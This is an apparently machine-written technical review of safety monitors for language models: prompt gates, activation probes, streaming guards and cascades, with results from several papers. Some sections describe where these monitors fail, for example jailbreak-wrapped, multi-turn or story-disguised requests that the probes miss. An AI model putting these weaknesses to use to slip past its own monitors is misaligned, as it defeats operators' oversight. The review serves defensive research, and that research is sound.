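# Prompt gates and in-generation monitors for language model safety

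## What a monitor can read at each stage of a response

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside a language model and tries to catch harmful requests or answers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse), so many developers add a separate check. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call these checks guardrails in their survey, *SoK*, and note that they don't change the model's weights.

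A *prompt-time gate* accepts or rejects a request using only the prompt, before the model starts responding. An *in-decoding monitor* scores the response while the model is generating it and can stop it partway. Other monitors check the finished response to determine whether it is released. What each can catch depends heavily on what information exists when it acts, which is easiest to see by following one request through a model.

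### From prompt to streamed answer

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps.

The serving software first splits the request into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn, so the last token of the prompt is usually formatting rather than part of the question.

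In the next stage, *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long. These vectors are called *hidden states*, or *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets each vector include information from earlier tokens, but causal masking blocks information from later ones. The state at "Wi-Fi" therefore cannot reflect the words "without the password" if they come after it.

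Only the state at the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, so it is the natural one to read. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two further reasons. At the final layer, a single linear projection turns this state into scores for the first token of the answer, so whatever a linear classifier can extract there is also available to the model's output stage. The model also has not generated anything yet, so the reading does not mix information about the prompt with the effects of text already written. Causal masking lets information from the whole prompt reach the last position, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier will find it there. For this reason, Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, examines the states at earlier prompt tokens, which prefill computes anyway.

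Prefill ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. The system picks one, and *decoding* begins: the model processes the new token, produces probabilities for the next one, the system picks again, and so on to the end of the response. For a prompt $X$ and a response $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the probability of the whole response as

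$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$.

At each layer, attention uses two vectors for each earlier token. The key governs how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the content they draw. Neither changes once computed, so the system stores both in the *KV cache* and processes only the newest token at each decoding step, instead of reprocessing the whole prompt. *PrefillOnly* (2025) puts the cache at around 12 GB for a request of 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized open model from Meta, or about 120 kilobytes per token. A monitor that reads the generating model's hidden states uses vectors the model has just computed, whereas a separate *guard model* (a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) needs more computation and memory because it has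 to process the text itself and keep its own cache.

Causal masking also applies during decoding, so the hidden state at response position $t$ depends only on the prompt and the response tokens up to $t$. Published notation differs by one position. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes token $t$ in the inputs to the state at $t$, while *AERIC* (2026) writes $h_t$ for the state from which the model produces token $t$. Under both conventions, the state exists before the next token does, so a fast enough monitor can block that token before anyone reads it. Before the model writes a harmful sentence, the monitor can at most detect signs that one is likely.

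Two runs on the same prompt can also produce different text. Many services draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, but even if the system always takes the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), rounding errors can change the text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that at 16-bit precision, changing only the number of requests processed together changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens in 25%. At 32-bit precision, none of the 5,610 cases per model diverged. The classifiers reading the hidden states were robust, but their input varied. An in-decoding monitor may therefore reach different verdicts on the same request depending on server conditions, such as how many requests are processed together.

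Most chat services *stream* the response, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. If a monitor fires at token 80, the user may already have read the first 79. Any harmful text among them is *exposed text*, and stopping the response doesn't undo the exposure. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first few tokens until the first check, which briefly delays the response.

### Linear probes and thresholds

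A hidden state is a list of numbers, and the simplest way to turn it into a warning is a *linear probe*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the probe's weights, $b$ the constant and $s$ the score. To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the language model and save the hidden states. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, leaving the language model unchanged, until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

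The method varies between papers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take states from a middle layer of the model and, in their simplest version, average the weighted sums over every token of the prompt. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. The term *activation probe* covers both kinds. Researchers originally used probes to study what networks represent. Probes are appealing as monitors mostly because they add little computation, since the model has already produced the states they use. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in Gemini, Google's main language model.

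A monitor turns a score $s$ into a decision with a *threshold* $\tau$, raising an alarm when $s > \tau$. Han and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, reasoning that a response scoring above it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. That is right only if the scores behave like true probabilities, which the formula does not ensure. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold on a separate set of examples, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Like probes, guard models and monitors that use token probabilities need a threshold.

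### Measuring whether the alarms are right

Take 1,000 responses, of which 40 are harmful. A monitor flags 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 are harmful.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30/50 = 0.60. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches, here 30/40 = 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is 0.67 here. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that the monitor flags, here 20/960, or about 2.1%. It directly measures *over-refusal*, the blocking of harmless requests. Plain accuracy is close to useless here because the monitor's 97% is barely higher than the 96% that a monitor would get by never raising an alarm.

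Precision depends on how common harm is. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, runs on traffic where only 4 responses in 10,000 are harmful, it catches 3 of the 4 and raises about 208 false alarms, so its precision drops to roughly 1.4%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built, 3.66% of prompt-response pairs are harmful, which is closer to the first case.

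All of these figures also change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. To compare monitors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot precision against recall across all thresholds and report the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful items, which is 0.04 in the example. Some papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 no matter how rare harm is, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still have poor precision.

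These measures show whether a monitor picked out the right responses, but not when it did so. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows how badly misleading this can be for a failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. Every method tested there scored nearly perfectly on response-level measures, including a rule based only on response length. To test a monitor meant to stop a response early, researchers also need to mark where the failure begins and compare each alarm with that point.

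### When it looks, what it reads, and which label it learned

One of the three design choices that largely define a monitor is when it runs. Wang and colleagues divide monitors into those that act before the model processes the input, during its computation, and after it has produced an output. Mishra and colleagues specify the timing more exactly with a classifier $C(p, r^{\le k})$, which takes the prompt $p$ and the first $k$ tokens of the response $r$. The classifier is a prompt-time gate when $k = 0$ and classifies a finished response when $k$ equals the full length. Between those extremes, a monitor might run once at the first token, at a few checkpoints, or at every token.

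A monitor can read text, token probabilities or hidden states. A text monitor works on any model, including one that its operator can reach only through a remote service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used two text monitors, one reading the input and one reading the output as it streamed. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Token probabilities require more access than text but less than hidden states, because a service can report them without revealing anything else. The model computes these probabilities from the final layer's hidden state, so the two inputs are not fully separate.

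Reading hidden states has a speed advantage. *AERIC* builds on this by defining a *same-pass monitor*, which uses only quantities that ordinary generation has already produced, such as the current hidden state, a stored summary of the prompt and the monitor's own earlier scores. It never reruns the generating model or calls a separate guard.

Monitors also differ in the labels they are trained on. A *prompt label* records whether the request is harmful, and a *response label* records whether the answer is. For the Wi-Fi question, both models get the same prompt label, "harmful", but only the model that listed the steps gets a harmful response label. A monitor trained on prompt labels learns to recognise harmful requests, so it will flag one even when the model was about to refuse it.

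When a monitor acts and which label it uses are separate choices, so a monitor that acts before the response need not use prompt labels. Han and colleagues read hidden states before decoding to try to predict whether the response will be harmful. They train one probe to estimate the probability that the instruction is unsafe and another to estimate the probability that the model will comply, then multiply the two. If the instruction is almost certainly unsafe (0.9) but the model is unlikely to comply (0.2), the product is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the system lets the model respond, probably with a refusal.

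Cunningham and colleagues' monitor reads every token and needs a score throughout the response, but they have only one label for each whole exchange, prompt and response together. This is a problem because the opening words of a harmful answer may be innocent, and a probe that learns to flag them will also flag harmless answers that begin the same way.

### Three meanings of "prefix"

"Prefix" has three meanings in the literature. In work on streaming, it usually means the *response prefix*, the part of the response written so far, which grows by one token at each step.

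It can also mean a *probe phrase*, a short fixed text that the system appends out of the user's sight to measure the probability the model assigns to it. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) appends typical openings of an agreement or a refusal to the prompt, and calls them prefixes because an answer could start with them. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appends a phrase to the response written so far. Neither method is same-pass, because the model has to process the added words.

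The remaining sense comes from server engineering, where *prefix caching* means keeping the keys and values from one request and reusing them when another request starts with the same text. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a documentation page for the widely used serving program vLLM, describes this as having almost no downside and leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Prefix caching is also why probe phrases take little compute, since the prompt is already in the cache and the model processes only the few tokens of the phrase.

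### The main families of monitor

| Family | When it looks | What it reads | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Before the response | Prompt text | Prompt | Input classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Activation probe on the prompt | During or at the end of prefill | Hidden states at prompt tokens | Prompt, sometimes with the model's compliance | Kramár and colleagues; Han and colleagues |
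| Probe phrase after the prompt | After prefill | Token probabilities | Prompt | Yang and colleagues |
| Probe phrase after the response prefix | At sampled decoding steps | Token probabilities | Response | Zhao and colleagues |
| Activation probe during decoding | At every token | Hidden states | Response, sometimes with the point where harm begins | Cunningham and colleagues; *AERIC* |
| Streaming guard model | At every token or every few tokens | Response text, with or without the prompt | Response | Output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* |
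| Guard model on the finished response | At the end | Prompt and response text | Response | Full-response classifiers in Mishra and colleagues |

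## Gates that judge the prompt before any output

Unlike a monitor that waits for the response, a prompt-time gate blocks a request before the model writes anything, so no text is exposed. The operator also avoids paying to generate an answer that nobody will receive, which saves more when answers run to thousands of tokens. But the gate has to decide without the answer, so it will block some requests that the model would have refused anyway.

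Most gates are either guard models that read the text of the prompt or activation probes that read the hidden states from prefill.

### Reading the text or the activations

A text guard usually stands between the user and the main model. It processes the prompt with its own layers, and the main model starts only if the guard's verdict is "safe". Two well-known guards are Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and WildGuard, with 7 billion. An operator can also instruct a general-purpose model to classify the prompt, as Kramár and colleagues did with several versions of Gemini.

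All of this takes time. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total delay of a system that filters both prompts and responses as

$$L_{\text{guard}} = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}},$$

where the terms are the times for the prompt filter, the main model, the response filter and the network traffic to the two filters. A gate on its own needs only the prompt filter and its share of the network time. They cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. Their own probe, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, reads Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer state at the last prompt token and took under 1 millisecond. The main model does have to process the prompt first, so a request that the probe blocks still costs a prefill. A text guard at the front saves even that.

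The small probe looks surprisingly accurate. Khatri and colleagues report an F1 of 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset of 26,000 human-model interactions, against 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. But they trained the probe on AEGIS's own training split and took the guards' scores from another paper, so the comparison probably favours the probe. Their 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset covers only its plain requests, not its jailbreaks. On BeaverTails, the probe got 82.7% and the guards ranged from 71.8% to 89.9%, but the labels describe responses rather than prompts, so it is a poor test of a prompt gate. It seems fair to conclude that a small probe can keep up with a text guard on prompts like those it trained on, but has problems with other prompts.

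### SafeSwitch: harm multiplied by compliance

Han and colleagues' SafeSwitch is a pair of probes, one that predicts whether the request is unsafe and one that predicts whether the model will comply.

Han and colleagues arrived at this split by plotting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and harmful prompts that it answered. The groups overlapped in the early layers and separated in the later ones. In the deep layers, the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refused and answered ones. They concluded that recognising a harmful request and deciding to refuse it are largely independent processes in the model. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence for that, but the split also worked better in practice than a single probe trained to predict harmful responses directly, which scored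 at least 4 points lower.

They built their training data from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 45 categories. A probe trained on those and on ordinary questions might just learn how benchmark requests are phrased, so they had GPT-4 rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a friend's party. They also added some reading-comprehension questions, bringing the set to 11,000 instructions, and kept a fifth for evaluation.

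In its pure gate form, the system then works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt, and both probes read the hidden state at the last prompt token. Each probe is a two-layer network with fewer than a million parameters.
2. The system multiplies the two probes' outputs.
3. If the product exceeds 0.5, the system switches on a "refusal head", a set of extra weights added to the model's output layer that makes refusals with an explanation more likely. Otherwise the model answers normally.

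Probes on the last few layers reached an F1 above 85% before the model had generated anything. Larger probes did only slightly better in a test with the single direct probe, where a one-layer version scored 84.2% and the best larger network scored 86.2%.

Letting the model write a few tokens first helped more, but only for the compliance probe, presumably because refusals tend to be recognizable from their opening words. The unsafe-request probe got much worse, since the new tokens add noise and no information about the request. Han and colleagues therefore used the request probe before decoding and the compliance probe after three tokens. This raised the F1 above 90% for Llama and above 87% for the three other models they tested.

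They also fitted a curve to the relation between F1 and computation:

$$F(T) = U - A \cdot 2^{-T/B}, \qquad T = i + \frac{l}{L},$$

where $i$ is the number of decoded tokens, $l$ the layer that the probe reads, $L$ the model's total number of layers, and $A$, $B$ and $U$ are fitted constants. The ceiling $U$ came out between 87.4% and 90.9% for the four models, so waiting for the rest of the response would add very little.

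The main SafeSwitch experiments use the three-token version, which makes it a slight hybrid rather than a pure gate, though three tokens are easy to hold back. With it, Llama's rate of complying with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 58.1% to 6.6%, and its score on a test of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests fell from 73.5 to 62.5. Leaving the refusal head on for every prompt lowered compliance to 2.3% but cut that same score to 36.5, so it helps to use the probes to decide when to switch the head on.

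The 6.6% is somewhat optimistic because both the probes and the refusal head were trained on SORRY-Bench data. When Han and colleagues trained the refusal head only on a different benchmark, TrustLLM, Llama still complied with 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

The probes missed a harmful request placed in a list of innocent ones, and they did badly on topics such as financial advice and religious promotion. They also falsely flagged a history question about discrimination under Jim Crow, a question about bombing an enemy base in a video game, and one about killing a mosquito.

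### The same request inside a jailbreak

Doda tested SafeSwitch-style probes on disguised requests. He used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalent probes for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three read the last prompt token and were trained only on undisguised requests. He scored each SORRY-Bench request that the probes had not trained on twice, once as written and once wrapped in a jailbreak template from the HarmBench benchmark. He measured false positives on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

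| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The first two rows use the same underlying requests, so the wrapping accounts for the whole drop. The same probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two benchmarks that were not in their training data, so unfamiliar sources don't explain it. The operator can't simply lower the threshold, because that would raise the false-positive rate, which is already between 23% and 36% on XSTest.

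Doda first checked whether the probes were too small by widening their first layer from 64 weighted sums to as many as 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3.

He then looked at which directions in the hidden state the probe responds to. With 64 weighted sums, it responds to at most 64 directions out of Llama's 4,096, and a change along any other direction leaves the score as it was. For a direction $d$, Doda measured the share of its squared length that falls within the probe's directions:

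$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

where $\Pi_W$ projects onto those directions. For the average difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, the share was 9.0% to 12.6%, depending on the model. For the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, it was only 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction in Llama would score about 1.6% (64/4,096), so the probe barely registers what sets the missed jailbreaks apart. The jailbreaks it did catch were mostly those whose final state still resembled that of a plain harmful request. A wider probe trained on the same plain requests has little reason to learn anything else, which may be why widening it didn't help.

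### Why the highest score over all tokens doesn't work

If the signal is gone by the last token, an obvious fix is to run the probe at every prompt token and take the highest score. Doda found some support for this in the missed jailbreaks that contained the original request word for word (87 prompts for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo3). In every one, the probe scored above its threshold somewhere inside the request. For Llama, the peak score in the request averaged 0.998, against 0.174 at the last token.

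Taking the maximum score across all tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which makes it useless as a gate. On Llama, XSTest prompts averaged 0.229 at the last token, but their highest score at any token averaged 0.998, the same as the peak inside the harmful requests. The probe had trained only on last-token states, so nothing in its training discouraged high scores at other tokens. The 0.998 peak on the harmful words therefore isn't strong evidence that the probe detects harm there, since harmless questions produce the same peak.

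Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of states. He compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two *hidden Markov models*, one on harmful training prompts and one on harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions (two, in this case), each of which tends to produce its own kind of state. A new prompt's compressed states $z_1, \dots, z_T$ then get the score

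$$s = \frac{1}{T}\,\log \frac{P_{\text{harmful}}(z_1, \dots, z_T)}{P_{\text{harmless}}(z_1, \dots, z_T)},$$

which is high when the harmful model explains the sequence better. Dividing by the length $T$ keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just for being long.

This caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. Overall detection of wrapped requests was 97% or 98%, and the false positive rate on XSTest fell to between 6% and 15%. The result is more impressive because Doda had fitted the models and chosen the threshold on plain prompts alone.

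Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use. This caution is justified because the harmless test prompts are XSTest questions without any jailbreak-style framing. A model that reacted only to long role-play framing would do well on this comparison, but it would also block harmless requests wrapped in an elaborate story. Testing harmless requests in the jailbreak templates would show whether this happens, but Doda's evaluation doesn't include them.

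### Which cues the probes pick up

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue more broadly that probes on prompts mostly learn surface features of the training data. They trained classifiers on last-token states from seven models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On datasets they had not trained on, they caught 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, a similar benchmark. Classifiers trained on larger models' states did no better.

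To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues ran several tests:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. It scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Near-perfect accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require any grasp of harm.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts with innocent ones and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The right answer for every such prompt is "harmless". The probes were right on only 8% to 37% of them.
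- They paraphrased the bread-type prompts to change the phrasing while keeping the harmless meaning. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.
- They ran the probes on XSTest's harmless questions and got false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

So the probes had learned trigger words such as "kill" and the typical phrasing of harmful requests. Probing a different layer or using another type of classifier made little difference.

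The models did much better than the probes when instructed to classify the prompts. Three of them labelled at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly, and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. A model used this way is in effect a text guard, and its accuracy suggests that the models can represent harm in a form that the probes failed to use. But Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for four standard datasets, not for XSTest or the reworded prompts, where the probes had performed poorly.

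Doda's results suggest that this collapse is weaker evidence against probes in general than the headline numbers imply. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 29% of HarmBench's prompts, whereas the SafeSwitch probe caught at least 96%, and neither had trained on HarmBench. The SafeSwitch data covers 45 categories of harm and pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure, so a probe can't separate them by phrasing alone. Training data seems to explain most of the collapse, but not all of it, since the SafeSwitch probes still had trouble with XSTest and with wrapped requests.

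David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, try to get the best of both approaches by asking the model to classify the prompt and then reading a probe instead of the model's reply. After the user's message, they append a hidden instruction of 29 tokens telling the model to begin its response by labelling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction from the cache, and the model answers the user as if it had never been there. (Prefix Probing also appends hidden text, but reads token probabilities.)

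The evaluation used three models and nine datasets containing malicious prompts, each time leaving the test dataset out of training. The instruction improved the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. On HarmBench, the score for Llama rose from 81 to 91. Appending an unrelated fact about the ocean did not improve Llama's results, so extra text alone is not enough.

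Asking the model to sort the input into class "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as naming the real classes, so the signal doesn't depend on the word "malicious" in the instruction. This doesn't show that the probe detects harm itself, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. Naming the real classes did help when they allowed only 1% false positives, which is closer to how an operator would run a gate.

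### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built gates to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. Someone defending a network may ask how a famous breach happened, and a programmer may ask the model to check code for vulnerabilities.

Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so a user can put one harmful sentence next to whole code repositories. Training a probe on such prompts is expensive because the hidden states for a full dataset don't fit in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues put the increase in training cost at 22 times, so they wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

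Probes that average over the prompt miss most attacks in long prompts, because a harmful request that takes up 20 tokens out of 900,000 hardly changes the average. One linear probe with averaging missed 99.1% of these attacks. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token before averaging, still missed 87.9%.

The MultiMax architecture uses maxima instead. A small network first transforms each token's hidden state into a vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ "heads" has a learned vector $v_h$ and picks out the token that scores highest on it, and the probe adds up the results:

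$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j.$$

No amount of harmless code around the request lowers the maximum score. Unlike the probe in Doda's failed experiment, this probe learns from all the tokens in a prompt, so training can lower high scores on harmless tokens.

Maxima still have a weakness in long prompts, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, and tokens were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe about 59% of the time. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long-prompt attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens,

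$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight, and then uses the highest window. A single odd token now has less influence, while a harmful sentence can still fill a window.

The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier. None of the probes in it trained on long prompts.

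| Test set | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | MultiMax | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long prompts with code | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
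| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly disguised requests | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe solves the long-prompt problem fairly well, and it beats Flash on known jailbreaks. It does much worse on conversations that turn harmful gradually and on requests that another model has disguised as part of a story. The weighted error obscures these weaknesses because it gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on security questions 2. A probe can therefore miss 42% of disguised attacks and still have an error of 2.6%. Those weights make sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, because even a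 false-positive rate of 0.7% produces 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. An operator more worried about a rare catastrophic request would want different weights.

Two other approaches had similar overall errors. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had a 2.4% error but took more resources to train. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found one with a 2.5% error that also relies on maxima. The differences between the best probes trained on short prompts were not statistically significant.

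### Sending the doubtful cases to a larger model

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, so an operator can afford to run it on everything and call Flash only when the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of *cascade* (a cheap monitor that passes suspicious or uncertain cases to a more accurate, costlier one). It uses two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$:

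$$f(S) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the larger model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2, \end{cases}$$

where $f_p(S)$ is the probe's score for prompt $S$. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the larger model and raises the cost.

The cascade of probe and Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In the best configuration, only a small share of the prompts went to Flash (Kramár and colleagues report 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix). Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive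 model, gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of cost.

A cascade can correct the probe only where the probe is unsure. A disguised attack that scores below $\tau_1$ passes without the larger model examining it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google DeepMind still considered probes good enough to use on cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, where they supplement the model's training to refuse.

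## How far the prompt determines the response

A prompt-time gate has to predict the answer before the model writes it, and the same request can lead to different answers. Even the best possible gate would therefore make some errors that a monitor reading the answer could avoid. A short calculation shows how large this disadvantage is.

### The best possible forecast after t tokens

Let $z$ be 1 if the full response turns out to be harmful and 0 if it doesn't, and let

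$$q_t = P(z = 1 \mid X, y_{\le t})$$

be the probability of harm given the prompt $X$ and the first $t$ tokens of the response. A gate has only the prompt, so the best it can do is $q_0$.

Suppose a monitor outputs a probability and its error is the squared distance between that probability and $z$. The forecast with the lowest expected error is $q_t$ itself. With probability $q_t$ the response is harmful and the error is $(1-q_t)^2$; otherwise the error is $q_t^2$. The expected error is

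$$q_t(1-q_t)^2 + (1-q_t)\,q_t^2 = q_t(1-q_t),$$

which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty.

Now the model writes another token. Some tokens would raise the probability of harm and others would lower it, but the average over all possible tokens, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal $q_t$. It follows that

$$q_t(1-q_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[q_{t+1}(1-q_{t+1}) \mid X, y_{\le t}\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(q_{t+1} \mid X, y_{\le t}\big).$$

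Each new token reduces the best achievable error, averaged over the possible responses, by exactly the variance it adds to the forecasts. That variance can't be negative, so the average error never rises as the response gets longer.

If a model answers a prompt harmfully 30% of the time, the best gate has an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The first few tokens might then move the probability of harm to 0.9, if the model starts to cooperate, or to 0.05, if it starts to decline. The model has to start cooperating 29.4% of the time for the average to stay at 0.3. The error after those tokens is 0.294 × 0.09 + 0.706 × 0.0475, or about 0.06.

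The gate can either block this request every time, even though 70% of the responses would have been harmless, or let it through and stop none of the harmful ones. A monitor that stops only responses with cooperative openings catches 88% of the harmful responses, and 90% of the responses it stops are harmful.

This result holds only on average. In a single response, a token can move the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.5 and leave the monitor less certain. The result also describes the best possible forecast, so it limits how well monitors trained to predict harm in advance can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a real classifier improves with more text. SafeSwitch's probe for unsafe requests, for example, got worse when it read response tokens. The calculation also ignores any harm from text already shown to the user.

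### When the prompt fixes the answer

The argument depends on randomness in generation. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the model and the prompt together fix every token of the response, so $q_0$ is 0 or 1 and the best achievable error is zero before the first token. The gate then has all the information it needs, but it still has to predict what the model will write. It could do that by running the model, but this defeats the purpose of a low-compute check before generation.

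In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no prompt gate that runs significantly faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that cryptographic time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but gives little information about how well gates work on ordinary models and ordinary traffic.

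In practice, rounding errors can still change the text. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran two models with greedy decoding five times on each of 876 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical responses for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. A gate only has to predict whether the response will be harmful, though, and that doesn't necessarily change when the wording does.

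### How often the outcome varies

Larsen measured this too, on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four *temperatures* (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens) and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. On average, 24.9% of the prompts had responses with different labels.

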